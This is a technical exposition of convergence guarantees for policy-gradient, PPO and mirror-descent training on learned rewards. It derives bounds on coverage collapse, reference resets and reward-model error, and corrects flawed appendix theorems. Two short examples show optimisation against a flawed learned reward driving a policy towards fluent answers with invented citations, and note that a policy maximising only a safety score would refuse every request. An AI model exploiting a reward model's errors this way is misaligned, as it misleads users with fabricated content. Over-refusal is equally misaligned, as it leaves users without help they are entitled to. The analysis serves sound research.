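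Regularisation gives a convergence rate that looks much better. An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability across actions, is equivalent to a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution. With this term in the objective, the regularised gap is at most |∇|²/μ for some constant μ. Each step of size η then removes at least a fraction ημ/2 of the remaining gap, so the gap shrinks exponentially in the number of steps, which is known as a linear rate.

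Earlier work proved that entropy-regularised softmax policy gradient converges exponentially fast to the optimum of the regularised objective when the policy has a separate logit for every action in every state. *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends this result to policies that are linear in fixed features, even when states and actions are continuous. The proof uses exact gradients in continuous time and assumes that the features can represent the regularised value of every policy. The exponential rate is positive but depends on where training starts.

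This constant can be tiny. In *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026) derive an explicit constant. For a single prompt and a softmax policy, μ equals β times the square of the smallest probability the policy gives to any response. Since a good policy gives bad responses very little probability, μ is small near the solution. For example, with two responses that score 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the best regularised policy gives the bad response a probability of about 0.000045, and μ is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even with a step size of 1, the bound guarantees only that the gap shrinks by a factor of 2.7 in ten billion steps.

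Raising β improves the constant but moves the regularised optimum away from the best policy for r̂. To get within a target error τ of the highest reward, β must shrink with τ, which makes the smallest probability shrink exponentially. Labbi and colleagues' sample bound for softmax policies is therefore exponential in 1/τ. Their result does apply to sampled gradients and to the last iterate, and it gives a linear rate down to a noise floor that can be lowered with larger batches.

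To fix this, they replace the exponential in the softmax with a power function, so that probabilities fall more gently as scores fall, and change the regulariser to match. The bound becomes polynomial, growing as τ⁻¹² at the best setting, so halving the target error still multiplies the bound by about 4,000. In their experiments, PPO with the new function learned faster than standard PPO on a pole-balancing task with noisy rewards and on a grid where only one path leads to the reward.

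### Coverage can collapse from a good start

Audrey Huang and colleagues construct a case in which p does not stay reasonable even though the base model is already good. The case has one prompt, and the base model's coverage number is 6.

| Response | Score | Probability under the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | 1 − 3τ | 1/3 |
| About 1/τ others | 0 | 1/2 in total |

The theorem covers REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient method that PPO builds on, with exact gradients, a separate logit for each response and a constant step size η of at most 1/5. It holds with or without a KL penalty towards the base model. For any τ up to 1/64, the policy's coverage number must rise above e^(1/(4√τ))/7 before the policy can reach an error of τ and stay there, which takes at least e^(1/(4√τ)) / (630 η √τ) steps.

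At η = 0.2 and τ = 0.001, the coverage number rises from 6 to at least 388 and the run takes at least 680 steps. At τ = 0.0001, the coverage number exceeds ten billion and the run takes at least 57 billion steps. Best-of-N sampling would find the best response within a few dozen attempts.

The slope formula explains the collapse. At the start Ĵ is about 1/2, so the best response and the runner-up both score about 1/2 above average. The runner-up is twice as likely, so its logit rises twice as fast. This increases its lead, which makes its next update even larger relative to the best response's. Each zero-scoring response is so rare that its logit barely moves, so these responses lose probability mainly because the runner-up's logit keeps rising. The best response soon loses probability for the same reason.

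Expected reward rises throughout, because moving probability from a zero-scoring response to the runner-up raises it by almost 1 per unit of probability, while moving probability from the best response to the runner-up lowers it by only 3τ. At τ = 0.001, expected reward climbs from 0.499 to about 0.996, so the reward curve looks healthy even though the probability of the best response falls from 0.167 to below 0.003.

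A KL penalty towards the base model can't prevent this, because it has to be weak. The best policy under the penalty gives the runner-up odds of 2e^(−3τ/β) against the best response. For an error of τ, these odds must be at most 1/2, so β must be at most 3τ/log 4, or about 2.2τ. Such a weak penalty has little effect until the best response has become extremely rare, but it still reduces the minimum number of steps at τ = 0.001 from about 4 × 10²⁵ to 680.

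The theorem's exponentially many steps raise expected reward only slightly, because the second-best response scores just 3τ below the best one. At τ = 0.0001, gradient ascent needs the 57 billion steps to raise expected reward from about 0.9997 to 0.9999. So the construction does not show that gradient ascent gets stuck at a bad policy when it starts from a good one.

Audrey Huang and colleagues use a modified example to show a visible plateau. In it, the second-best response scores 0.8 and the best response starts at a probability of 1/16. Gradient ascent with a weak KL penalty was slow but feasible in this example, taking 7,364 steps to reach an expected reward of 0.99.

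The theorem also concerns plain gradient ascent rather than PPO. The first step of each PPO cycle is a policy gradient step, so the same mechanism should apply, but clipping, sample reuse and optimisers that rescale the gradient change the path the policy takes. It is not known whether clipping alone can preserve coverage.

### Mirror descent

The collapse happens because each logit's update is proportional to the response's current probability. Mirror descent, an older optimisation method, updates the probabilities directly and avoids this factor. In each round it finds the policy that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty towards the current policy π_t. The solution is

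π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) exp( r̂(x, y) / β ).

Each round multiplies the odds between two responses by a factor that depends only on their scores, however rare the responses are. In the million-to-one example with β = 1, the odds of the good response grow 2.7-fold per round, and its probability passes one half after 14 rounds. Gradient ascent takes 500,000 steps to reach the same point.

The convergence proof is short. Fix a prompt and let p_t be the total probability of its best responses after t rounds. The update implies

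(highest score − expected score after round t + 1) / β ≤ log( p_{t+1} / p_t ).

So the gap can stay large only while the best responses keep multiplying their probability, and that probability cannot exceed 1. Summing over t rounds, the gaps add up to at most β log(1/p₀). Expected reward never falls from one round to the next, so the last gap is the smallest. Averaging over prompts gives

Ĵ_max − Ĵ(π_t) ≤ β log C_base / t.

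This guarantee applies to the last iterate and depends only on the base model's coverage. The bound is only about eight times as large for a base model that produces the best response once in a million attempts as for one that produces it once in six.

A language model has too many possible responses for the update to be applied exactly, so a network has to approximate it. The proofs differ mainly in how they control the approximation error.

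### Global results for neural PPO

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) gave an early result of this kind in *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy*. They analysed a variant of PPO that limits each policy update with a KL penalty instead of clipping. The policy and critic are overparametrised networks, with far more parameters than the task needs, which lets them follow the ideal mirror descent updates closely. The policy converges to the global optimum at a sublinear rate, slower than the exponential decay described above.

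Nai-Chieh Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, proved the first global result for a variant with clipping. Each of its N rounds has three steps:

1. Train a two-layer network to estimate the expected future reward of each action.
2. For each state in the batch, take K mirror descent steps on the clipped objective, treating the action probabilities themselves as the parameters. This produces a target policy.
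3. Fit a two-layer policy network to the target by least squares, on actions drawn uniformly at random.

Standard PPO has no target policy and follows the gradient of the clipped objective directly. The proof is manageable because it separates finding a better policy from fitting the network.

With wide enough networks and enough training in each round, the smallest optimisation gap among the N policies falls as 1/√N (a best-iterate guarantee). The clip range affects only the constant in the bound, because clipping determines whether an inner step takes effect for each action without changing the step's size. The first inner step always takes effect because the ratio starts at 1, so between 1 and K steps take effect for any clip range. The bound covers all of these cases, and its rate comes from the step size, which shrinks as 1/√N. A poor clip range could still slow training by a constant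 factor.

The proof's constant includes an average of the ratio between how often the best policy and the current policy visit each state and action. Nai-Chieh Huang and colleagues also assume that this average stays below a fixed limit throughout the run, an assumption that coverage collapse would violate. Other parts of the set-up fit language models badly. The policy starts out uniform, so the theorem doesn't account for pretraining, without which almost all uniformly drawn next tokens would be nonsense. The bound also contains 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so it becomes infinite at γ = 1, the usual setting for language models.

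### Resetting the reference policy

Audrey Huang and colleagues approximate mirror descent with a method closer to ordinary training. They keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. The training between two replacements then approximates one mirror descent update.

The resets allow a much stronger penalty. β had to shrink with τ when the reference was fixed, so that the policy could move far enough from the base model, but it can stay constant with resets because each round needs only a small improvement and the improvements add up. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to its current reference, so the best responses can't become rare within a round.

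Their central theorem tolerates some error in each round. Suppose that after each of N rounds the KL divergence from the ideal update is at most 1/(64 C_base N² log(eN)). Then the final policy satisfies

Ĵ_max − Ĵ(π_N) ≤ β log(2C_base) / N,

and on most prompts every policy in the run produces a best response at least half as often as the base model. For C_base = 6, β = 1 and 100 rounds, the final error is at most 0.025, and the coverage guarantee holds for at least 79% of prompts.

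The tolerance is strict, at about 5 × 10⁻⁸ in this example. The one to four gradient steps per batch common in practice are unlikely to meet it. The theorem's condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In the modified example, training with 100 gradient steps between resets reached an expected reward of 0.99 after 2,911 steps in total. With 10 steps between resets, it reached the same reward after 520 steps, although each round ended further from its ideal update.

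### PPO-NoClip and the role of regularisation

The theorem does not show how to meet the tolerance, but PPO-NoClip provably does so in a simplified setting. In each round, it samples a batch of responses from the current policy, takes several gradient steps on that batch using probability ratios, and then resets the reference. Unlike PPO, it computes these ratios for whole responses instead of tokens, uses raw scores, and has no critic.

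The analysis assumes a softmax-linear policy. Each response y to a prompt x has a fixed vector of d features, φ(x, y), and π(y | x) is proportional to exp(φ(x, y)·θ). This models training on top of frozen pretrained features. The reward must be linear in the same features, which ensures that the policy class contains every ideal update. A learned reward r̂ would therefore have to be linear in the policy's own features, which RLHF does not guarantee.

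Let B be the largest feature length times the length of the reward's weight vector. With β = B, the ideal update never gives a response more than e⁴, or about 55, times its current probability. This ratio plays the same part within a round as the coverage coefficient in the first inequality, and here it has a limit that doesn't depend on τ. Up to logarithmic factors, PPO-NoClip reaches an error of τ with high probability using

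C_base B³ / τ³ gradient steps and C_base B³ d / τ³ samples.

The number of rounds grows as 1/τ, and the tolerance makes the number of steps per round grow as C_base/τ², so the total number of samples grows as C_base/τ³. Halving the target error therefore takes about eight times as many samples.

In the construction with the close runner-up, ignoring constants and logarithms, this polynomial bound of 1/τ³ is smaller than the exponential lower bound for REINFORCE only when the target error is below about 0.0001. At larger target errors, the two theorems don't establish which method is faster, and the evidence for resets comes from the small example with 7,364 and 520 steps.

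### What clipping adds in PPO-Lite

PPO-Lite is PPO-NoClip with clipped ratios. Its sample bound has the same form, C_base·R³/τ³ times a measure of the policy class's complexity, where R is the reward's maximum size. The bound requires only that the policy class contains every ideal update and that each round ends close to the maximum of the clipped objective, whereas the PPO-NoClip bound requires softmax-linear policies. For general networks, the result therefore bounds the number of samples but not the number of gradient steps.

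Clipping limits how much a single sample can inflate a policy's estimated performance. Suppose a batch contains one rare response with a high score. Without clipping, a policy that makes this response 1,000 times more likely gets 1,000 times the credit for it, and can look excellent because of that one sample. Clipping caps the credit, so the required batch size depends on the clip limits and not on the largest probability ratio that occurs during training. In the softmax-linear setting, the KL penalty already limits these ratios, and clipping has no further theoretical benefit.

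PPO-Lite sets its clip limits from the penalty strength β. The ideal update changes each response's probability by at most a factor of e^(2R/β), so PPO-Lite clips ratios to between e^(−2R/β) and e^(2R/β). This is the narrowest interval guaranteed to leave the ideal update unchanged. At β = R, it runs from 0.14 to 7.4. PPO's usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 would correspond to a β of about 10R, though PPO applies them to single tokens rather than whole responses. A stronger penalty calls for tighter clipping, which is a reason to tune the two together.

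Some practical systems already reset their reference. Audrey Huang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and ProRL, a method for very long training runs. Both still differ from the theory because they work with tokens and large nonlinear networks.

### The best policy for r̂ can still be a bad one

Like the stationary-point theorems, these proofs hold whether or not r̂ is right. "Best response" means the one with the highest learned score, and coverage means coverage of that response. In RLHF, resetting the reference policy removes the protection that a fixed reference gives against an unreliable reward model, because a moving reference doesn't limit how far the policy can drift from its starting point as it is optimized for r̂.

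In the earlier example, a fluent answer with an invented citation has the highest learned score, 1.0, but a true reward of 0.1. If the base model gives this answer a probability of 1/6, the careful answer 1/3 and the incomplete one 1/2, then 25 rounds of exact mirror descent with β = 1 raise the average learned reward from 0.68 to 0.997 and lower the average true reward from 0.62 to 0.11.

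## If the learned reward is never wrong by more than ε, how good is the final policy?

The final policy's true reward falls short of the best possible by at most 2ε plus the optimisation gap that training leaves. The proof takes three lines and applies to any training method. An appendix to *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Chenghua Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim, that PPO always ends within a constant multiple of ε of the best policy. That claim is false as worded because it leaves out the optimisation gap.

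### A theorem about PPO on a learned reward

The paper is mainly about a reward model that labels some of its own training data. Theorem 2 in its appendix concerns PPO on the finished reward model. It has three assumptions:

- **Uniform error.** The learned reward is within ε of the true reward for every prompt and response.
- **Lipschitz reward.** The scores of two responses differ by at most a constant L_R times the distance between the responses.
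- **Bounded updates.** No update moves the policy's parameters further than some fixed distance.

The conclusion is that PPO converges to a policy π with

J\*(π_best) − J\*(π) ≤ Kε

for some constant K, where π_best is the best policy under the true reward. The proof has four steps.

1. The performance difference lemma, a standard identity, expresses the shortfall of π as an average advantage. The average runs over the responses π_best would give, and the advantages are those under π.
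2. Reward errors of at most ε change the advantages by at most ε, and therefore change the policy gradient by at most Cε for some constant C.
3. By standard results on stochastic gradient descent, the policy converges to a stationary point of Ĵ.
4. The error in the gradient is proportional to ε, so the final policy is within Kε of the best one.

The first step is correct but doesn't help much. For a single prompt with one score per response, the identity only restates the shortfall as the average score of π_best minus the average score of π, without bounding it.

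### The gradient error is limited

The second step is right except for the constant. The advantage error can reach 2ε, because a response's score can be ε too high while the policy's average score is ε too low.

The claim about the gradient follows from the policy gradient formula:

∇Ĵ − ∇J\* = E[ (r̂(x, y) − r\*(x, y)) ∇log π(y | x) ].

The first factor is at most ε in absolute value, so if S is the greatest length of ∇log π(y | x) over all responses, the two gradients differ by at most Sε.

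For a response of T tokens, the constant can be reduced because the average norm of ∇log π(y | x) is at most Π√T, where Π is the limit for one token. The gradient error is therefore at most εΠ√T, or about 1.1Π for 500 tokens and ε = 0.05.

Both versions need an upper limit on ∇log π, which Theorem 2 doesn't assume. The theorem's Lipschitz condition applies to the reward, so it can't replace this limit. The condition also excludes almost no rewards. If we assign each token in the vocabulary a different integer and pad all responses to the same length, any two different responses are at least 1 apart, so any reward between −1 and 1 meets the condition with L_R = 2. Chenghua Huang and colleagues scaled rewards to this range in their PPO runs.

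### Bounded updates don't imply convergence

Gradient ascent on the function −x² shows why the third step fails. At x = 1 the slope is −2, so with a step size of 1, the first update moves x to −1. The next update moves it back to 1 and the cycle repeats, so x never converges even though every gradient is exact and every update has length 2.

For its standard results, the proof cites a review by Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016). Those results require more than bounded updates:

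- The objective's gradient must change smoothly.
- The average update must point sufficiently along the true gradient and have a comparable length.
- The noise must be limited.
- The step size must be small enough, or shrink at a suitable rate.

Reward error breaks the second requirement when the objective is J\*. That requirement implies that the average update is zero wherever ∇J\* is zero, but ∇Ĵ can have a length of up to Sε at such a point.

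Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, cover this case. If the gradient error never exceeds ζ, then after n steps of size η,

average squared gradient ≤ 2Δ₀ / (ηn) + ηLσ² + ζ².

This is the earlier bound for inexact gradient ascent with an added term for noise of variance σ². Longer training with smaller steps removes the first two terms but not ζ². This floor is tight because, if the error is the same vector everywhere, the algorithm stops where the true gradient cancels it, and the squared gradient there is ζ².

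With ζ = Sε, gradient ascent on the learned reward therefore brings the squared gradient of J\* down to about S²ε². This guarantee applies to the true reward, but it bounds only the gradient, not the quality of the policy.

### A perfect reward and a poor policy

The fourth step assumes that a policy is good if the gradient there is small. If this were always true, PPO would find an optimal policy whenever ε = 0, because Kε would be zero for any K.

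The two-weight policy from Jin and colleagues is a counterexample. It has weights u and v and chooses the better of two responses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−uv)). The better response scores 1, the other scores 0, and the learned reward is perfect. For either response, ∇log π is a multiple of (v, u).

Suppose training starts at u = 1 and v = −1, where p is 0.27. Every PPO gradient step, clipped or not, then moves the weights along the direction (−1, 1), so v stays equal to −u. The product uv is therefore never positive, and p never exceeds one half. With exact gradients and small steps, the policy converges to the stationary point u = v = 0. Its true reward there is 0.5 when 1 was available, even though all three assumptions hold and ε is zero.

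This example shows that the theorem is false as worded, but a real network would almost never start exactly on such a line. Poor coverage is a more realistic obstacle. If every response has its own logit, the earlier inequality between the gradient and the optimisation gap gives a constant K, but K can be enormous when coverage is poor.

The theorem also omits the KL penalty, which Chenghua Huang and colleagues used in their experiments with an initial coefficient β of 0.2. Suppose two responses are worth 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform and β stays at 0.2. The best policy under the penalty then chooses the worse response with probability 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.0067. Even with a perfect reward and perfect optimisation, its expected true reward is about 0.0067 below the maximum, and no choice of K accounts for this.

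The appendix describes its analysis as rigorous, but the paper's discussion section acknowledges that the method still needs a rigorous theoretical analysis.

### Why the loss is still limited

In general, an error in the gradient can make the solution arbitrarily bad. Ajalloeian and Stich give an example in which the function equals |x| away from zero and a constant error of −2 is added to its slope. Starting from x = 2 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves 0.1 further from the minimum at every step. The squared slope stays at 1, below the floor of 4, so the gradient guarantee holds even as the function's value grows without limit.

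Reward error can't do this, because the distorted gradient is the exact gradient of Ĵ, and Ĵ is within ε of J\* for every policy. Comparing the values of the two objectives therefore gives a better result than comparing their gradients.

Write Δ for the optimisation gap of π. Then

J\*(π_best) ≤ Ĵ(π_best) + ε

Ĵ(π_best) ≤ Ĵ(π) + Δ

Ĵ(π) ≤ J\*(π) + ε

The first and third lines hold because the two rewards never differ by more than ε. The second is the definition of the optimisation gap. Adding them gives

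J\*(π_best) − J\*(π) ≤ 2ε + Δ.

This argument requires no assumptions about smoothness, clipping, the critic or the network. It applies to whichever checkpoint developers deploy. If they consider only policies that a given network can represent, π_best and Δ are both defined over that set.

Theorem 2 would therefore be correct with K = 2 if PPO always closed the optimisation gap. A guarantee on true reward also requires a theorem that bounds Δ. In the earlier example of periodic resets, the gap is at most 0.025 after 100 rounds, so with ε = 0.05 the final policy is within 0.125 of the best true reward. After 1,000 rounds the gap is at most 0.0025, and the final policy is within 0.1025 of the best. Further training cannot bring this guarantee below 2ε = 0.10.

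### No smaller constant will do

An example with two responses shows that the 2ε bound is tight. Suppose their true rewards are 1 and 1 − 2ε, and the reward model underrates the first by ε and overrates the second by ε. Both then have a learned reward of 1 − ε, so a policy that maximizes learned reward can always choose the second response and lose 2ε in true reward. At ε = 0.05, the true rewards are 1 and 0.9, both learned rewards are 0.95, and the policy can lose 0.1.

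| Response | True reward r\* | Learned reward r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A policy that always gives B has the highest possible learned reward, so its optimisation gap is zero. Its true reward is 0.10 below the best, which is exactly 2ε.

The loss can be nearly as large without a tie. If B's true reward is 0.901 and its learned reward is 0.951, B is the only optimum for r̂, and the loss is 0.099. The optimisation gap can also add its full amount to the loss. If B's true reward is 0.87 and its learned reward is 0.92, a policy stuck at B has a gap of 0.03 and a true loss of 0.13.

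A better algorithm could not avoid this loss using only r̂. Suppose 100 responses all have a learned reward of 0.95, but the true reward is 1.00 for one of them and 0.90 for the rest. Any policy gives at least one response a probability of 1% or less. If that response is the best one, the policy loses at least 0.099. Only new information about the true reward, such as more human comparisons, could help.

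### Which errors matter

The first line of the proof requires only that r̂ doesn't underrate π_best's responses by more than ε on average, and the third requires only that it doesn't overrate the trained policy's responses by more than ε on average. Errors on responses that neither policy gives don't affect the loss.

The uniform condition covers every response the trained policy might give. This matters because nobody knows in advance which ones it will give, and training makes responses with high learned rewards more likely, including those whose reward r̂ overestimates.

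The free constant b(x) for each prompt does not loosen the bound, because it shifts Ĵ(π_best) and Ĵ(π) by the same average amount and cancels when the three lines are added. Like a baseline, it also leaves the exact policy gradient unchanged.

The best constant to subtract for a prompt makes the largest positive and negative errors equal in size, so ε is half the difference between them. In the earlier example with the invented citation, the reward model underrated two responses by 0.1 and overrated the third by 0.9. The largest raw error would give a bound of 1.8, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. Subtracting 0.4 from each error leaves −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, so ε is 0.5 and the bound is 1.0. The actual loss was 0.8.

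The bound can also use a separate error ε(x) for each prompt:

J\*(π_best) − J\*(π) ≤ 2E[ ε(x) ] + Δ.

Suppose the error is 0.5 on 1% of prompts and 0.01 on the others. Using the largest error gives a bound of 1.0 plus the gap, while using the average error gives about 0.03 plus the gap. So a reward model can be very wrong on a few prompts and still give a useful guarantee on average, though not for those prompts.

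The final policy can be good even when ε is large. If r̂ is exactly twice r\*, both rewards have the same best policies. For true rewards that range from 0 to 1, ε is still 0.5, and the bound allows a loss of 1.0, although the actual loss is zero if there is no optimisation gap.

### Reward error in PPO's convergence bound

In the theorem of Döring and colleagues, the expected squared gradient has a floor of 12T²Π²δ², where δ is the systematic error in the advantage estimates. So far δ has measured the critic's error in predicting r̂. If we apply the theorem to J\* and treat PPO's advantages as imperfect estimates of the advantages under r\*, δ can also include the reward error.

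Suppose the reward comes only at the end of the response, there is no discounting, and the critic predicts r̂ perfectly. Let e = r̂ − r\*. The advantage error of a token is the change it makes to the expected value of e:

E[ e | sₜ, yₜ ] − E[ e | sₜ ].

Both terms lie between −ε and ε, so the advantage error is at most 2ε for every token. Setting δ = 2ε gives a floor of 48T²Π²ε².

The formal definition of δ allows a smaller value. It uses the mean squared error over the policy's own tokens, and the second term above is the average of the first over the next token. Subtracting an average can't increase a mean square, and the mean square of the first term is at most ε². Hence δ ≤ ε, and the floor becomes

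12T²Π²ε².

If the critic also has an error of δ_c in predicting r̂, then δ is at most δ_c + ε. A better critic can't reduce ε.

This floor is much higher than it needs to be. At a stationary point of Ĵ, the direct argument bounds the squared gradient of J\* by TΠ²ε², which is smaller than the floor by a factor of 12T, or 6,000 for 500 tokens. At ε = 0.05 and 500 tokens, the floor from Döring and colleagues is 15 times the trivial bound of TΠ² for rewards between −1 and 1, while the direct bound is 0.25% of that trivial bound.

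### What halving ε achieves

For responses of 500 tokens, the bounds change as follows when the reward error falls from 0.05 to 0.025.

| Quantity | Formula | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of true reward due to reward error | 2ε | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Error in the policy gradient | √T Π ε | 1.12Π | 0.56Π |
| Squared gradient of J\* at a stationary point of Ĵ | TΠ²ε² | 1.25Π² | 0.31Π² |
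| Floor in the theorem of Döring and colleagues | 12T²Π²ε² | 7,500Π² | 1,875Π² |

The last two rows fall by a factor of four only because they measure squared gradients. The gradients themselves fall by half, like the first two rows.

Halving ε cuts the bound on true loss by less than half if an optimisation gap Δ remains. With Δ = 0.30, the bound falls from 0.40 to 0.35, and better optimisation would help more. With Δ = 0.01, it falls from 0.11 to 0.06. These figures hold Δ fixed, but Δ may change because a new reward model gives PPO a new optimisation problem.

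A floor proportional to ε² doesn't by itself imply that the loss of true reward is proportional to ε². Ajalloeian and Stich prove such a result under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient norm to be at least 2μ times the remaining loss everywhere, for some μ > 0. Under this condition, the remaining loss falls to about ζ²/(2μ), which is S²ε²/(2μ) here.

The tight example violates this condition. When the policy gives response A a probability of 0.001, the squared gradient of J\* in the log-odds of A is about 10⁻⁸, while the loss is 0.0999. As that probability approaches zero, the gradient also approaches zero and the loss approaches 0.10, so no positive μ satisfies the condition for every policy.

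### A second appendix theorem

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, apply PPO to program repair, where a language model writes patches for software bugs. One reward model learns from test results to predict the quality of a patch, and another divides that score among the edited lines. An appendix theorem assumes a smooth policy and bounded rewards. It states that after n updates with batch size B, the smallest expected squared gradient is of order

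1/√n + σ²/B,

where σ² is the variance of the gradient estimates.

The proof is a single sentence that cites the "standard PPO convergence analysis" in the original PPO paper by Schulman and colleagues. That paper contains no convergence theorem, rate or proof. Its closest statements are that the clipped objective is a lower bound on the unclipped one and that, in the theory behind an older method called TRPO, a related objective with a KL penalty is a lower bound on the policy's performance. Neither bound shows that PPO converges.

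The bound that Döring and colleagues prove has two similar terms, plus others for clipping and for errors in the advantage estimates. The rate in *BOOSTAPR* lacks these additional terms, although its training runs made four passes over each batch and used a learned critic with λ = 0.95. Its theorem also concerns the gradient of the learned reward, so even a complete proof wouldn't bound the loss of true reward.

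The 2ε bound doesn't help here either, because the reward model takes only the patch as input, not the bug report. Suppose there are two bugs and two patches, and each patch fixes a different bug and fails on the other. A successful repair has a true reward of 1 and a failed one 0. The true reward of the first patch minus that of the second is +1 for one bug and −1 for the other. The reward model predicts the same difference for both bugs, so it is wrong by 1 or more for at least one of them. Even if the best constant is added to the learned reward for each prompt, ε is at least 0.5, so the bound allows a loss of 1, the largest possible.

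Yet the policy trained with this reward model solved 40.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, compared with 38.9% for the policy whose reward model was also given the bug's context. The large ε probably did so little damage because a policy working on one bug rarely writes a patch for a different one. The uniform error includes such mismatched pairs, but they rarely come up during PPO training.

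Li and colleagues suggest that extra context worsens results because the reward model learns to give higher scores to patches for easier bugs. If it raised the scores of all patches for a bug by the same amount, this would only add a constant to the reward for that prompt, which would not change the best policy or the exact gradient. The extra context could therefore explain the difference in results only if it made the critic's task harder or made the reward model worse at comparing patches for the same bug.

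## How does the KL penalty change the guarantee?

With a KL penalty of weight β, the worst-case loss due to a reward error of ε falls from 2ε to ε²/(2β), provided that β is large enough compared with ε and that PPO finds the best penalised policy. Halving the reward error then reduces the bound to a quarter instead of a half. But the new bound applies to true reward minus the penalty. The penalty also lowers the true reward itself, by an amount that grows with β.

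### The best policy under the penalty

Fix a prompt and let r be any reward, learned or true. Define the policy

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ).

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log( π_r(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Averaging this over the responses of any policy π and subtracting the penalty gives

E_π[ r ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_r).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only when π equals π_r. So π_r is the unique best policy, and every other policy falls short of it by exactly β KL(π ‖ π_r). *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) uses the same identity for multi-step problems, where the divergence compares whole sequences of actions.

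With the KL penalty, the optimal policy is stochastic. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the reference policy's odds of one response over another by 2.7 if the first scores 0.1 higher, and by 20 if it scores 0.3 higher. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) see this randomness as an advantage, because a policy that only maximised a safety score would tend to refuse every request.

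The formula gives the optimum but does not show that PPO reaches it. The earlier example of coverage collapse showed that gradient ascent can take extremely long even with a penalty.

### From reward error to loss

Let e = r̂ − r\* be the reward error, π\* the best penalised policy for r\*, and π̂ the best one for r̂. The closed form implies that π̂(y) is proportional to π\*(y) exp( e(y)/β ). A path of policies connects the two:

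π_s(y) ∝ π\*(y) exp( s e(y)/β ), with s running from 0 to 1.

Let A(s) = log E_π\*[ exp(s e/β) ]. Its first derivative is the average of e under π_s divided by β, and its second derivative is the variance of e under π_s divided by β². Since log(π̂/π\*) = e/β − A(1), the divergence KL(π̂ ‖ π\*) equals A′(1) − A(1). Integration by parts turns this into the integral of s A″(s). Multiplying by β gives the loss in penalised true reward:

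loss = (1/β) ∫₀¹ s Var_s(e) ds ≤ (1/(2β)) max_s Var_s(e) ≤ ε²/(2β).

The last step holds because a quantity between −ε and ε has a variance of at most ε². The same bound holds when averaged over many prompts. As before, adding a constant to all scores for a prompt has no effect. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar variance bound with 1/β in place of 1/(2β).

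Without a KL penalty, a small error in the learned reward can switch the policy completely from one response to another. The penalty makes the same error shift the probabilities only a little. Because the penalized objective is smooth around its maximum, a small shift away from that maximum lowers it by an amount proportional to the square of the shift.

The two-response example that made the 2ε bound tight shows how close the new bound is to the exact loss. The true rewards are 1 and 1 − 2ε, both learned rewards are 1 − ε, and the reference policy is uniform, so the exact loss is β log cosh(ε/β).

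| β | ε | ε²/(2β) | 2ε | Exact loss in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.10 | 0.0120 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0031 | 0.05 | 0.0031 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.043 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.05 | 0.018 |

The 2ε bound still holds with the KL penalty, because the three-line argument still works when the same penalty is added to both sides. It is the better bound when β is below ε/4, as in the third row.

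The gain applies only to the penalised objective. In the first row, π\* has a true reward of 0.973 and π̂ has 0.950, a difference of 0.023. The penalised loss is only 0.012 because π̂ stays at the reference policy, so its penalty is 0.011 lower than that of π\*.

PPO also leaves an optimisation gap Δ, now measured on the penalised learned reward. By the shortfall identity, Δ = β KL(π ‖ π̂) for the trained policy π. Expanding β KL(π ‖ π\*) in the same way gives

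total loss = Δ + ( E_π[e] − E_π̂[e] ) + β KL(π̂ ‖ π\*).

Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two averages can differ when the KL divergence is small, bounds the middle term by ε√(2Δ/β). The three terms then add up to a square:

total loss ≤ ( √Δ + ε/√(2β) )².

With ε = 0.05, β = 0.1 and Δ = 0.01, the bound with the KL penalty is 0.045, compared with 0.11 for the plain bound 2ε + Δ. Halving ε lowers the KL bound to 0.024, less than a twofold improvement. The improvement approaches fourfold only when the optimisation gap Δ is well below ε²/(2β).

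The variance along the whole path is hard to measure, since nobody can sample from π\*. But if the largest and smallest errors differ by at most β, a lemma by Liu shows that the loss of π̂ is at most 0.72/β times the variance of e under π̂ alone. Developers could estimate that variance from fresh human judgements of the trained policy's responses, though they would still have to assume the condition on the range of e.

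### What the penalty costs in true reward

A policy that always gives the best response y_best has a KL divergence of log(1/π_ref(y_best)) from the reference policy. Its penalised true reward is therefore the highest true reward minus β times this logarithm. Since π\* has at least as high a penalised reward, and removing the penalty can only raise the figure,

J\*(π_best) − J\*(π\*) ≤ β log( 1 / π_ref(y_best) ).

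With many prompts, the right-hand side is an average over prompts and is at most β log C_base, where C_base is the base model's coverage number.

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0.6, and the reference policy gives the best response a probability of 1%. At β = 0.1, the bound on the expected reward lost to the penalty is 0.46. The optimal policy under the penalty gives the best response a probability of 0.36, so the actual loss is 0.26. At β = 0.02, the bound is 0.09 and the actual loss is negligible.

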